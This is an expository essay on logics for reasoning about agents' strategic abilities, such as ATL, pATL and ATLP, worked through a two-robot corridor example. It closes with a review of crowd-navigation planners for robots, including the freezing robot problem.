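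Suppose A has just entered the corridor and can still back out. A safe crossing is worth 1 to A, a collision −20, and backing out 0. A expects B to wait if B heard the message and to drive in otherwise. If A thinks there is a 90% chance that B heard it, the expected value of continuing is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1, so A should back out. At 98% the value is 0.98 − 0.4 = 0.58, so A should continue, even though the epistemic state in the table is the same in both cases.

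After each step, A also has to update its models of B. For each model, it works out what B would have done and observed and revises B's probabilities to match. It then gives more weight to the models that best explain A's own observations. A model of B may itself contain a model of A, so practical versions limit this nesting to a fixed depth. They therefore can't represent common knowledge, which requires unlimited nesting. An epistemic state can represent it with a single world and a link from that world to itself for each agent.

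## When is an agent able to bring something about?

To find out whether A is able to do something, a planner has to look for a strategy that works whatever B does. The planner needs a model of every situation the robots can reach, because A may wait several rounds before it goes. Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman (2002) set out the logic ATL for such questions in *Alternating-time temporal logic*. They had in mind open systems, whose behaviour depends partly on an environment that the designer does not control.

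### The corridor as a game

ATL describes a concurrent game structure. Bulling, Goranko and Jamroga (2015), in *Logics for Reasoning About Strategic Abilities in Multi-player Games*, give it five parts:

- Agt, a finite set of agents
- St, a set of states
- Act, a set of actions
- act(a, q), the actions open to agent a in state q, of which there is always at least one
- out(q, α₁, …, αₖ), the single state that follows q when the k agents take the actions α₁ to αₖ

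A labelling specifies which facts are true in each state. All the agents choose at the same time, so none sees the others' choices first.

The corridor needs five states. We assume that a robot drives away once it has crossed and that neither robot can move after a crash. The dashes mark combinations that cannot occur.

| State | Both go | Only A goes | Only B goes | Both wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
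| start | crash | A across | B across | start |
| A across | – | – | both across | A across |
| B across | – | both across | – | B across |
| both across | – | – | – | both across |
| crash | – | – | – | crash |

A strategy assigns an action to each state or, if the agent has memory, to each sequence of states so far. A play is an infinite sequence of states that the agents' choices can produce. Writing C for a group of agents, since A is already a robot, the truth condition is:

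⟨⟨C⟩⟩φ is true at q if and only if the members of C have a joint strategy such that φ is true of every play from q in which they follow it.

In ATL, φ begins with a word about time. Xφ means that φ is true in the next state, Gφ that it is true from now on, and Fφ that it is true sooner or later. Three formulas describe A's position at the start:

- ⟨⟨A⟩⟩G ¬crash is true. A can wait until B has crossed, and can wait for ever if B never does.
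- ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F (A is across) is false. If A never enters while B is at the far end, B can also wait for ever. If A does enter, B may enter in the same round.
- ⟨⟨A, B⟩⟩F (A is across) is true, because A can go while B waits.

A cannot guarantee that it ever crosses, but B cannot guarantee that A never does. If B goes, it stops A from crossing in that round. If A waited, though, B is now out of the way and A can cross alone. If B waits, A may go.

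### What the worst case says about the others

The truth condition covers everything B could do, including things B would never choose. Bulling and colleagues describe this as treating the agents outside the group as a single adversary, regardless of how rational they are. The structure contains no probabilities, and it contains preferences only if a modeller adds facts that represent them.

A true formula is useful because A can rely on its strategy without knowing anything about B's habits. A's way of avoiding a collision, for example, works whether B is careful, late or has a stuck accelerator. A false formula is less informative, since it doesn't imply that B is hostile, or even that A is unlikely to get across. If B happened to wait every time, A could cross every day for a year even though ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F (A is across) was false at the start of every meeting.

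Broersen (2010), in *CTL.STIT*, objects that by this standard people can't in general open doors, because somebody might be holding the door shut from the other side. He describes ability in this sense as "of a very idealized kind". Nobody can list in advance every condition an action needs, and many of those conditions depend on other agents behaving normally. A planner can relax the standard by considering only some of B's responses, but it then needs a reason to leave out the rest.

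The structure also doesn't record who is allowed to do what. In an example from Bulling and colleagues, a prison gives secret passwords to people who are authorised to leave. Frank, a prisoner, has learned the passwords and has bribed Charlie, an internal guard, to keep quiet. Frank can't guarantee his escape alone, because Charlie may still alert the guards at the exits, but the two of them can guarantee it together. Charlie alone can guarantee that Frank never escapes, but he can't guarantee that the guards catch Frank, who can keep walking between the exits without trying either. The model gives Frank the same actions it would give a member of staff who knew the passwords.

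### What groups can and cannot guarantee

Marc Pauly's coalition logic covers a single round. Its formula [C]φ means the same as ⟨⟨C⟩⟩Xφ. Bulling and colleagues use it to describe a player who can guarantee that she will be rich, and can guarantee that she will be happy, but cannot guarantee both, because the two results need different actions.

Pauly also worked out which combinations of group powers are possible. With one condition that later work added for games with infinitely many outcomes, a list of powers fits some one-round game exactly when:

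1. A group that can guarantee φ can also guarantee anything that follows from φ.
2. No group can guarantee a contradiction.
3. Every group can guarantee that some state or other comes next.
4. If one group can guarantee φ and another can guarantee ψ, and they have no members in common, together they can guarantee both.
5. If some combination of everybody's actions leads to φ, all the agents together can guarantee φ.
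6. If all the agents together can guarantee a state from some set, they can guarantee one particular state in that set.

A planner can use these conditions to check its records. Suppose one engineer has recorded that A can guarantee that it will be inside the corridor after the next round, and another has recorded that B can guarantee that the corridor will be empty then. By condition 4, the two robots together could guarantee that the corridor is both occupied and empty. Condition 2 rules this out, so at least one of the records is wrong.

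Wang introduces an operator for inability, defined as the negation of [C]φ. The operator adds no expressive power to coalition logic, but it makes the laws of inability easier to see. If a group is unable to ensure a goal, so is every smaller group within it, and the group is also unable to ensure any more demanding goal. So if all the robots on a site together are unable to ensure a goal, no team a planner forms from them can ensure it. But a team may be able to ensure a goal that one of its robots can't ensure alone, as A's crossing shows.

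An agent's inability to guarantee an outcome also doesn't mean that its opponent can prevent it. Wang's example is matching pennies, in which two players each show heads or tails, and the first wins if the coins match. The first player cannot guarantee a match and the second cannot prevent one, because each would have to know the other's choice before making their own.

Wang proposes stating safety requirements as inabilities, such as a system being unable to ensure harm, but warns that this is not a complete guarantee. Each robot in the corridor meets such a requirement, because the other can always prevent a crash by waiting, but they still crash if both go. A stronger requirement, which the corridor does not meet, is that no combination of choices ever leads to a crash. This is written ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G ¬crash, where ∅ is the group with no members.

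### Being able to and actually doing it

ATL can express that B could wait, but not that B is waiting. Logics of "seeing to it that" (STIT) can express both. Broersen combines one of these logics, which come from philosophy, with a logic of time. In his system, the truth of a formula depends on the current state, the course of events under way and the strategy each agent is following. A group sees to it that φ if its members' current strategies make φ true whatever strategies the others follow. Roughly, a group is able to bring about φ if it could see to it that φ.

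Suppose A goes and B waits, so A gets across. B has seen to it that there was no crash, because waiting rules one out. A alone has not seen to it that A got across, because B could also have gone, but A and B together have seen to it.

Statements about what an agent is doing can also serve as assumptions. Broersen's example is that if agent 1 is keeping a communication channel open, agents 2 and 3 can negotiate an agreement. ATL can express that agents 2 and 3 can negotiate an agreement, but not that agent 1 is keeping the channel open. Many rules have the same form; for example, you must carry your licence if you are driving. STIT formulas of this kind can express that B is following a strategy of waiting, but they do not settle whether anything obliges B to continue.

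### Two face-down cards

So far, the robots have known which state they are in. Pacuit (2011), in *Logic and Artificial Intelligence*, considers a player who must choose between two face-down cards, an Ace that wins and a Joker that loses. He asks whether she has a winning strategy, whether she knows that she has one, and whether she knows which one it is.

To answer, a modeller adds the links from epistemic states to the game. Write q ∼ q′ if the player cannot tell state q from state q′. She must have the same actions available in both, or her options would reveal which state she was in. There are two states here, one with the Ace on the left and one with it on the right. The rule "take the left card if the Ace is on the left, otherwise take the right card" wins in both, but she cannot follow it. A uniform strategy is one she can follow, because it prescribes the same action in states she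 cannot tell apart:

if q ∼ q′, then s(q) = s(q′)

"Take the left card" is uniform, and so is "take the right card". One of them wins, so she has a winning strategy even under this restriction. Whether she knows it depends on the order of two phrases:

- She knows that a winning strategy exists if, *for every* state q′ she considers possible, *there is* a uniform strategy that wins from q′.
- She knows which strategy wins if *there is* one uniform strategy that wins from *every* state q′ she considers possible.

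Knowing which strategy wins implies knowing that one exists, but not the other way round. The table shows what holds when the Ace is in fact on the left, and also includes a version in which the player suspects that the dealer may have used two Jokers.

| | She knows one card is the Ace | She thinks both may be Jokers |
|---|---|---|
| A uniform strategy wins | yes | yes |
| She knows that one does | yes | no |
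| She knows which one does | no | no |

The robots can face the same problem. Suppose A is inside the corridor, B is coming towards it, and there are two side bays. A knows that one bay is empty but not which. It therefore knows that it has a way to avoid the collision, but this is of little use unless there is time to look into a bay first. For planning, the important question is usually whether the agent knows which strategy works. Bulling and colleagues build that requirement into their version of ATL for incomplete information. *A Hennessy-Milner Theorem for ATL with Imperfect Information* (2020) also gives objective and subjective readings, and one based on common knowledge.

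Pacuit gives a further case in which the agent would not even learn that she had succeeded. Ann, who is blind, can flip a light switch or leave it alone. The light is off, so flipping the switch would turn it on. She doesn't know this beforehand, and after flipping it she still wouldn't know whether the light was on.

### Memory, questions and partners

Sometimes no uniform strategy works. Suppose A has to turn left at one junction and right at the next, and the junctions look alike. A must turn the same way at both unless it has memory and can count junctions.

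Memory can also make it useful to ask a question. In a second version of the prison story, Frank knows both passwords but not which guard is at which exit, and a wrong password gets him caught. He can ask Charlie, who tells him the truth. If Frank has no memory, this doesn't help, because when he returns to the exit he is in the same state as before and would ask again. If he remembers the answer, he and Charlie together can guarantee his escape. However, *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable* (2011) shows that no procedure for checking abilities works in every case when agents have memory and incomplete information.

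A group that has several working strategies must also coordinate on one of them. A and B can guarantee that both get across, either by letting A go first or by letting B go first. Even if each knows that both plans work, they crash if A follows the first plan and B follows the second. Bulling and colleagues mention that agents can avoid this by agreeing beforehand on a ranking of their joint strategies and always choosing the highest-ranked one that they commonly know will succeed. Without common knowledge, a group could rely on a leader or outsiders who can identify the right strategy, but somebody then has to tell the others.

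### Know-how

Moore's account of ability requires an agent to know which action will work. The account extends to plans, so an agent knows how to achieve p by a plan if it knows that the plan achieves p and can identify each action in it.

In *Know-How*, Singh argues that this suits agents that work out a plan in advance better than agents that react as they go. He represents an agent's choices as a tree. The agent performs the first action, sees how the world has changed, and picks one of the branches that follow. For example, a sailor can head for the equator and then set the sails for the wind he finds there. He is able to reach his destination if, whatever the wind, some setting will take him there. He doesn't need to have the tree in his head, because it only describes how he would choose.

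These trees resemble ATL strategies, with two main differences. Singh requires them to be finite, which limits how many actions the agent may need. He also drops the assumption that all agents act in synchronized steps. Other agents may act while the agent's own action is still under way, as when somebody puts a hand in front of a mug sliding across a table.

Singh calls what the trees define "raw ability", because it requires only that the right actions be available. Know-how also requires that the agent be able to choose them correctly, which depends on its beliefs. This matters when a planner tries to infer beliefs from behaviour. If a man leaves his umbrella closed in the rain, he may not have noticed the rain, he may want to get wet, or he may not know how to open the umbrella.

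Singh points out that, under raw ability, if Halley's comet will return whatever anybody does, then every agent is "able" to achieve its return. ATL has the same consequence, since a strategy that makes no difference still counts if φ is true of every play. To find out whether C can make a difference, a planner should therefore also check that ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩φ is false.

### From a proof to a plan

A proof that C can achieve something usually provides the strategy as well. With complete information, a program can test ⟨⟨C⟩⟩Fφ by working backwards:

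1. Mark every state in which φ is true.
2. Find an unmarked state in which C has a joint action that leads to a marked state whatever the others do. Mark it and record the action.
3. Repeat step 2 until there are no such states left.

C can guarantee φ from exactly the marked states, and the recorded actions form the plan. For A alone, with φ as "A is across", the program first marks the states *A across* and *both across*. It then marks *B across* and records Go. The start stays unmarked, because going could lead to a crash and waiting could leave both agents at the start. For A and B together, the program also marks the start and records that A goes while B waits.

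The method relies on a law that Bulling and colleagues state as ⟨⟨C⟩⟩Fφ ↔ φ ∨ ⟨⟨C⟩⟩X⟨⟨C⟩⟩Fφ. The law fails when agents have incomplete information. The program might then record different actions for states that an agent cannot tell apart.

*Generating Plans for Belief-Desire-Intention (BDI) Agents Using Alternating-Time Temporal Logic (ATL)* (Léveillé, 2025) presents ATLantis, a tool that turns strategies into agent programs. BDI agents follow the tradition Bratman started, and many run on plans written in the AgentSpeak language. Each plan has a goal, conditions on the agent's beliefs, and a list of actions. Programmers normally write these plans by hand, but ATLantis generates them from a model of the game and a goal in ATL. For every combination of things the agent might know or be unsure about, it uses the existing model checker MCMAS to look for a strategy and saves the result as a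 plan.

Léveillé tried ATLantis on Goldseeker, a game on a grid of four rows and three columns. Two agents start at random positions and must mine a treasure together, and each may mine only once. ATLantis produced 11,025 plans for one agent in just under five minutes. This number follows from the size of the grid. An agent may consider any non-empty set of the four rows possible, which gives 15 possibilities, and any non-empty set of the three columns, which gives 7. For the positions of two agents, the total is 15 × 7 × 15 × 7 = 11,025. A fifth row would raise it to 47,089.

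During the game, the agent looks around and, if its beliefs have changed, drops its old plan and starts the one that matches its new beliefs. Léveillé reports that the two agents eventually mine the treasure. At one point, an agent's plan has it move right when it is already at the edge, so it stays where it is. The strategy is still valid because it only has to reach the goal eventually, and MCMAS returns one strategy without looking for the best. A strategy guarantees success for an agent that follows it throughout, but not necessarily for one that takes the first step of one plan and then switches to another.

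ATLantis also uses a weaker test of ability than the one the card player fails. Léveillé counts a formula as true if the agent has a successful action in each of the states it cannot tell apart, even if the actions differ. By that test, the card player can win. (He also unusually uses "uniform" to mean that a strategy is the only one available.) If MCMAS finds no strategy for a range of possibilities, the tool looks for one it has already found for a specific case within that range, so a plan can depend on a guess. A wrong move in Goldseeker may add only a few steps, but a wrong guess about the side bays could cause a collision.

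Léveillé lists several limits of his tool. The plans are only as good as the model file, and they may fail in environments where the same actions can have different results. He has tested the tool on one game, and its running time grows exponentially. MCMAS also lets only one agent be uncertain, so the tool assumes that all the others know everything. If A's plan needed B's cooperation, the tool would assume that B knows A is inside the corridor, even if B had missed the message.

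## How is a prediction of the others' behaviour added to what they could do?

ATL accounts only for the worst that B could do, and cannot use the 70% waiting rate in A's logs. Bulling and Jamroga, in *What Agents Can Probably Enforce* (2009), added a way to include such predictions. They accept that the worst case is the right standard for space missions and security protocols. In many settings, though, the other agents may be friendly, indifferent or too poorly informed to do much damage, and a reasonable chance of success may be enough.

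Their logic, pATL, keeps the whole concurrent game structure and adds a set of prediction symbols, such as ω. Each symbol names a probabilistic description of how the other agents behave. The new operator is

⟨⟨C⟩⟩^p_ω φ

and it means that group C has a strategy that makes φ true with probability at least p if the agents outside C behave as ω describes. To test the formula, a program scores each of C's strategies with a success measure:

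success(s, ω, q, φ) = Σ holds(λ, φ) × P(λ)

The sum runs over the plays λ that start at state q. The term holds(λ, φ) is 1 if φ is true of the play and 0 otherwise, and P(λ) is the probability of that play when C follows s and the others follow ω. The formula is true if some strategy has a score of at least p. ATL can be written the same way with a minimum in place of the sum, so the score is 0 if φ fails on any possible play.

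The actions open to B and the prediction about B are separate parts of the model. If A revises its estimate from 0.7 to 0.9, only the meaning of ω changes, and B can still go. A can also keep several predictions, such as one for ordinary days and one for days when B is late. If an engineer deleted Go from B's list of actions because B seldom uses it, ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X(A is across) would become true in plain ATL, because the model would treat an unlikely action as an impossible one.

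### The corridor at 70%

Let ω be the prediction that B waits with probability 0.7. If A goes, the next state is *A across* with probability 0.7 and *crash* with probability 0.3, so the success measure for X(A is across) is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. If A waits, the measure is 0. So ⟨⟨A⟩⟩^0.7_ω X(A is across) is true, while the ATL formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X(A is across) is false. The two results are consistent because the first depends on ω, while the ATL formula requires A to succeed whatever B does.

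The calculation is more complicated if the robots may stay at the corridor for several rounds. If a log shows B waiting at 70% of meetings, we can't tell from it whether B chooses once per meeting or again each round. Bulling and Jamroga define a version of pATL for each case. In one, ω assigns probabilities to B's whole strategies, and B draws one and follows it for the entire play. In the other, ω assigns probabilities to B's actions in each state, and B draws again whenever it returns to that state. The table shows the probability that A eventually gets across.

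| How B behaves | A goes at once | A waits until B has crossed |
|---|---|---|
| One draw for the whole meeting | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| A new draw each round | 0.7 | 1 |

If B draws again each round, it will eventually go with probability 1, after 3.3 rounds on average, and A can then cross an empty corridor. This is not a guarantee in the ATL sense, because a play in which B waits forever is still possible, although it has probability zero. If B draws only once, an A that waits for B to go first is stuck whenever B has drawn Wait. An A with memory could watch for a round and then go, but pATL allows only memoryless strategies.

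Bulling and Jamroga prove that this difference holds in general. If B draws a whole strategy at random, and every strategy has a nonzero probability, then success with probability 1 is equivalent to an ATL guarantee. If B draws again each round, the equivalence fails except in games that never return to an earlier state before they end.

They were also surprised to find that the version with new draws is easier to check. Fixing B's probabilities in each state turns the game into a decision problem for one agent with random outcomes, and the checking time grows in proportion to the size of the model and the length of the formula. In the other version, the program has to add up probabilities over B's whole strategies, whose number usually grows exponentially with the size of the model. Checking this version is at least as hard as deciding whether a logical formula is satisfied by more than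 half of the assignments of true or false to its variables.

### When a probable success is worth the risk

The number p in a pATL formula is a threshold that somebody has to choose, and the choice depends on what is at stake. As before, a crossing is worth 1 to A and a collision −20, and waiting is worth 0. At 70%, going has an expected value of

0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−20) = −5.3

so A should wait, even though B will probably wait too. If B waits with probability p, going pays only when p − 20(1 − p) > 0, which means p > 20/21, or about 0.952. If a collision merely scratched the paint and cost 2, the threshold would be 2/3, and the same 70% would be enough. A prediction is therefore not yet a reason to rely on it.

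Waiting may also be worth more than 0. If B draws again each round, still waiting 70% of the time, and each round of delay lowers A's payoff by 0.1, then letting B cross first is worth about 0.67 to A on average, which makes going at once an even worse choice.

Past behaviour alone rarely supports a probability that high. If B waited exactly 20/21 of the time, it would still have a 38% chance of waiting twenty times in a row. That chance falls below 5% only at 62 waits in a row. Other evidence, such as a promise from B, might raise the estimate sooner.

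### Predictions without numbers

A planner without logs may still have some idea of how B will behave. *Reasoning about Temporal Properties of Rational Play* (Bulling, Jamroga and Dix) replaces the probabilities with sets of strategy profiles, where a profile assigns one strategy to each agent. In its logic, ATLP ("ATL with plausibility"), a term ω names such a set. The operator (set-pl ω) declares the profiles named by ω plausible, Pl restricts reasoning to plausible play, and Ph lifts that restriction to include all physically possible play.

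One of their formulas describes an emergency door and a guard:

Pl ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G(closed ∧ Ph ⟨⟨guard⟩⟩X ¬closed)

It is plausible that the door will always stay closed, even though the guard is physically able to open it at every moment. For the corridor, let ω contain the profiles in which B waits at the start. If only B has to play plausibly, A can guarantee a crossing in the next round. Under Ph, A cannot guarantee this, because B may still go. Restricting B alone makes sense when A has evidence about B's habits and wants to consider all its own options.

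A set of plausible behaviours is coarser than a probability. Once waiting counts as B's plausible behaviour, A's crossing is plausibly guaranteed, whether B waits 70% of the time or 99.9%. ATLP therefore cannot show whether B's probability of waiting is above A's threshold of 0.952. The plausible set is also the same for every agent, so the model cannot represent A and B having different expectations of each other.

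A formula in ATLP doesn't show where its set came from either. Bulling, Jamroga and Dix say their framework is semantically similar to social laws, which restrict what agents may do, but has a different motivation. ATLP describes what agents can be expected to do because it is rational, whereas social laws prescribe behaviour. If an engineer defined one set from B's logs and another from the site's rules, and B obeyed the rules, the two sets could be identical, and the planner would need a separate note of which one was a forecast.

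R-ATL, a 2025 logic of rational capability, uses preferences to narrow the choices. It describes what a group can enforce when each member avoids strongly dominated strategies. A strategy is strongly dominated if the agent has another that gives it a better result whatever the others do.

Suppose a driver approaches a red light while a pedestrian stands at the kerb. Stopping lowers the driver's payoff by 1 because of the lost time. A camera catches everyone who runs the light, and the fine lowers the payoff by 5. Driving on is therefore worse than stopping if the pedestrian stays put, and far worse if she steps out. The driver is able to drive onto the crossing, but no rational strategy does so. If the pedestrian knows the driver's preferences and trusts the driver to be rational in this weak sense, she can expect the car to stop.

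Without the camera, driving on is better whenever the pedestrian stays put, so it is no longer dominated. Likewise, in the corridor, B does better by going if A waits and by waiting if A goes, so neither action is dominated and B's preferences do not rule out a collision. The test is weak because it doesn't require an agent to consider what the others will choose, and B's best action in the corridor depends on A's choice.

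### Three sources of chance

Other logics place probabilities elsewhere in the game, and their names are confusingly similar. In 2007, Chen and Lu introduced PATL, with a capital P, in which the results of actions are random. *Strategic Abilities of Forgetful Agents in Stochastic Environments*, by Belardinelli, Jamroga and colleagues, defines PATL for games where a joint action can lead to several next states, each with its own probability. The group has to reach its threshold against every strategy the others might use. In the paper's example, voters consider candidates for a committee one at a time. A unanimous vote decides whether the candidate is selected, and a split vote selects the candidate with some probability between 0 and 1.

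Chance may also determine what another agent can do. *Alternating-time Temporal Logic with Stochastic Abilities* (Ballot, Malvone and colleagues, 2025) gives each agent a capacity, the set of actions it can take. The other agents cannot see this capacity, which is drawn from a known probability distribution. The paper's logic, ATL-SA, expresses how likely a group is to achieve a goal under that uncertainty.

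The table applies each logic to a different version of the corridor. The last column gives the highest probability with which A, acting alone, can be across after one round.

| Logic | What is random | In the corridor | A alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| PATL | the result of a joint action | the floor is wet, so A gets across in 9 of 10 attempts when B waits | 0 |
| pATL | the other agent's choice | B waits with probability 0.7 | 0.7 |
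| ATL-SA | the other agent's available actions | B's battery is flat with probability 0.2, and then it can only wait | 0.2 |

In the PATL version, A and B together get 0.9, but A alone gets 0 because B may go. In the ATL-SA version, A can count on the cases in which B cannot move, but B may still go in the others.

Mixing these sources produces wrong forecasts. Suppose B waited at 70 of 100 logged meetings. At 20 of the meetings its battery was flat, so it had to wait. At the other 80 it had a choice, and it waited at 50 of them. If A has just watched B drive up to the corridor, the relevant rate is 50 in 80, or 62.5%, not the overall 70%. Keeping B's battery charged would make B less likely to wait, without any change in its habits.

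Zaghbib, Ballot and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Alternating-Time Temporal Logic with Stochastic Abilities*, extend ATL-SA so that an observer can update these probabilities. The observer rules out every capacity that doesn't include an action it has seen, then rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1. In their example, a decoy computer system tries to find out how skilled an attacker is. The attacker is a beginner with probability 0.50, intermediate with 0.35 and advanced with 0.15. Only intermediate and advanced attackers can send targeted phishing messages, so after one such message the probabilities become 0 for a beginner, 0.70 for intermediate and 0.30 for advanced. None of these reaches the 80% confidence that the example requires. An attack through a previously unknown flaw would show that the attacker is advanced, because only that type can carry one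 out.

The update uses which actions each type can take, but not how often it takes them. All three types can run a basic network scan, so seeing one leaves the probabilities unchanged. If an advanced attacker sticks to simple methods, the probability that it is advanced stays at 0.15. In the corridor, seeing B wait would leave the probability that its battery is flat at 0.2. An observer who also knew that a charged B waits only 62.5% of the time would raise that probability to 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29. Interactive POMDPs use likelihoods in this way when they update their models of another agent. Zaghbib and colleagues call chance in transitions and chance in capacities "orthogonal", and leave a logic that combines them to future work.

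### When the others respond to the plan

The main objection to planning with a fixed prediction is that it may stop being true once the others respond to the plan. In pATL, the prediction ω is fixed before A chooses a strategy, and the success measure uses the same ω for every strategy A considers. Under ω, B can react to the state, for example by always stopping once A is inside, but not to A's new strategy of going whenever its logs look favourable.

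Suppose A and B are both timid, and each has waited at 97% of their meetings. A calculates that going is worth 0.97 − 0.03 × 20 = 0.37 and goes. B has the same values and a similar log, so it goes too, and they collide. The predictions were accurate until both robots acted on them. B might instead learn that A always goes and start waiting every time, which would help A. A can't tell from the logs of the timid period which will happen.

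A planner could return to plain ATL, whose guarantees hold however B responds, but then A can never guarantee that it crosses. A less drastic option is to predict only behaviour that remains stable when everyone expects it. A planner can do this in ATLP by declaring only Nash equilibria plausible. A Nash equilibrium is a strategy profile in which no agent would do better by changing only its own strategy. If B has the same values as A, one round in the corridor has two equilibria without random choices, one where A goes and B waits and one where B goes and A waits.

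This removes the collision from the plausible outcomes, but A still doesn't know which equilibrium to expect. If A goes, the only plausible response is for B to wait, so A counts as able to get across, and by the same reasoning so does B. If both robots act on this, they crash. Bulling, Jamroga and Dix notice the same effect in a version of matching pennies, and explain that a Nash equilibrium implicitly assumes that the agents coordinate somehow. There is also an equilibrium in which each robot goes with probability 1/21. It needs no coordination, but its expected value is 0 for both robots, the same as staying where they are.

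Another reply is to look for strategies that still work if the model is somewhat wrong. *Paper at AAMAS 2025*, an announcement from RWTH Aachen, describes work by Berthon, Katoen, Mittelmann and Murano on such strategies for agents with limited memory. They give upper bounds on the computation needed to check these strategies under fixed and arbitrary perturbations. If A applied the same idea to its estimate of 0.97, it could go if the error were at most 0.01, since 0.96 is above the threshold, but not if the error could be 0.03. Such a margin covers small errors in the logs, but not a switch by B from nearly always waiting to always going.

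A planner can also treat the prediction as an assumption that somebody has to verify. In assume-guarantee reasoning, an engineer checks one part of a system under an assumption about the rest, then separately checks that the rest satisfies it. Jamroga, Kurpiewski and Mikulski (2025), in *Towards Assume-Guarantee Verification of Abilities in Stochastic Multi-Agent Systems*, propose several schemes of this kind for a probabilistic version of ATL, mainly to split a hard verification problem into easier ones. For the corridor, one check would show that A's plan is worthwhile if B waits with probability at least 0.96, and the other would show that B's program waits that often when A follows the plan. This answers the objection because it tests B's response to the new plan instead of extrapolating from B's response to the old one. But it requires access to B's program, and the result holds only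 until that program changes.

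## What goes wrong when robots and vehicles confuse possible, probable and lawful behaviour?

Engineers cannot inspect how pedestrians make decisions, so a robot that moves among people depends on assumptions about them that nobody can check in advance. It can base those assumptions on what people can physically do, what they usually do, or what the rules tell them to do. A robot that guards against everything people could do may never move, but one that guards only against usual or lawful behaviour has no plan for a person who does something else.

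### Robots that freeze

*Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes the first of these failures, the freezing robot problem. Once a crowd becomes complex enough, the planner finds every path forward unsafe, and the robot stops.

A robot that forecasts each person's movement separately may find no safe path through a crowd. The area where each person might be grows with every second, until the areas together cover the whole floor. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) calls this an uncertainty explosion. Trautman and Krause argue that better forecasts of individuals would not solve the problem. Suppose five people walk side by side down a hallway towards the robot, and the robot knows exactly where each would walk if it weren't there. The row has no gap, so the robot still has nowhere to go. Real people would make room as the robot approached,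 but the forecast misses this because it treats their paths as independent of the robot's.

Their remedy, called interacting Gaussian processes (IGP), starts from a separate probability distribution over the paths of each person and of the robot. It then multiplies these by a factor ψ:

P(all paths) = ψ(all paths) × P(robot's path) × P(person 1's path) × … / Z

The factor ψ is small when two paths come too close at the same moment and near 1 otherwise, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The planner finds the most probable combination of paths, and the robot takes the next step of its own path in that combination.

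For example, a robot and a person approach each other in the middle of a hallway, and each can keep to the middle or step aside. Taken separately, the robot keeps to the middle with probability 0.9 and the person with probability 0.8. ψ is 0.02 if both keep to the middle and 1 otherwise. With this ψ, the most probable combination is that the robot keeps to the middle and the person steps aside. Given that the robot keeps to the middle, the probability that the person steps aside is 0.18/(0.18 + 0.0144), or about 93%, up from 20%.

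That increase comes entirely from the assumption that people avoid collisions. The robot's own preferences also affect the forecast. The probability that the person steps aside would be 33% if the robot were equally inclined to go straight or step aside, but it is 68% when the robot's preference for going straight is 0.9. A robot that is more inclined to go straight therefore predicts that people are more likely to step aside. That prediction may be right, but only if people have noticed the robot's inclination.

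### A robot in a cafeteria

In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues (2013) tested the idea in a university cafeteria at lunchtime. A wheeled robot had to travel 6 metres through unscripted crowds of five to thirty people. Over about three months, the team completed 488 runs with four planners and with human operators steering by remote control. Overhead cameras tracked the crowd, and the planners received data on only the five people most likely to collide with the robot.

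At first the customers hardly noticed the robot, so the team gave it the bulk of a human torso, a tablet for a face and a sun hat. A human supervisor stayed within a few metres and stopped the robot if it came within a metre of somebody and neither was making progress towards avoiding a collision. Those runs counted as unsafe.

The noncooperative planner forecast each person separately. It was compared with IGP and mgIGP, an extension of IGP that allows each person several possible destinations. The last column, recalculated from the published counts, estimates how often each planner would have been unsafe in the mix of crowd densities that the noncooperative planner faced.

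| Planner | Runs | Unsafe | Unsafe, same mix of crowds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noncooperative | 126 | 63% | 63% |
| IGP | 89 | 28% | 42% |
| mgIGP | 108 | 19% | 32% |

The noncooperative planner made a larger share of its runs in dense crowds, so the adjustment reduces mgIGP's advantage from a factor of more than three to about two. Some of the counts behind the adjustment are small, and the supervisor's presence probably influenced the crowd, as Trautman and colleagues acknowledge. Still, mgIGP did better at every density up to about 0.8 people per square metre. Above that, nearly every run with either planner was unsafe.

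The noncooperative robot often failed because excessive caution about people led it to creep along the walls, where its steering was too imprecise to avoid collisions. The fourth planner drove straight ahead at the highest speed it judged safe and stopped if it found none. It had no unsafe runs, but above 0.55 people per square metre it froze until the crowd thinned.

*Frozone* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues, 2020), a later method, still forecasts each pedestrian's path individually, but uses the forecasts to keep the robot from getting stuck. It computes the zone where the robot would freeze or get in pedestrians' way, then steers the robot around it. The paper reports over 80% less freezing than earlier methods in difficult indoor scenarios.

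### Everywhere somebody could be

An agent's reachable set contains every position it could occupy at a given time, based on where it is now and how fast it can move. Suppose B is 10 metres from its end of the corridor and has a top speed of 2 metres per second, so it needs at least 5 seconds to get there. If A can cross in 4 seconds, it can cross safely whatever B does, so planning for the worst case does not always mean waiting. But if B is already at the mouth of the corridor, its reachable set extends into the corridor at once, and A has to wait.

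An agent's reachable set, meaning all the positions it could occupy, grows quickly with time. A pedestrian who can move at 2 metres per second in any direction could be anywhere in an area of about 13 square metres after one second and 113 square metres after three. A predicted trajectory is a single path through that area, so a robot that plans around only this path treats most of the area as free, including places where the person may go.

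A planner can use both. It can choose a route from the predicted trajectory and use the reachable set to check that the robot could still stop or back out if the prediction failed. It can also adjust how widely the prediction spreads, which is the approach of Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*. Their planner uses a model of what the person wants, together with a number β for how well that model fits:

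P(action) ∝ exp(β × value of the action to the person)

If β is high, the person almost always takes the action with the highest value, and if β is 0, all actions are equally likely. The planner starts with probabilities for different values of β and updates them by Bayes' rule as the person moves. If the person does something unlikely under the model, such as walking round a puddle that the robot has not detected, the planner gives more weight to low values of β and its forecast spreads over more possible paths.

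In the corridor, suppose A's model values waiting at 1 unit more than going for B. A considers two values of β. B waits with probability 0.99 if β is 4.6 and 0.5 if β is 0. A gives the higher value a weight of 95%, so it expects B to wait with probability 0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.966. This is above the threshold of 0.952 from the earlier calculation, so A may enter.

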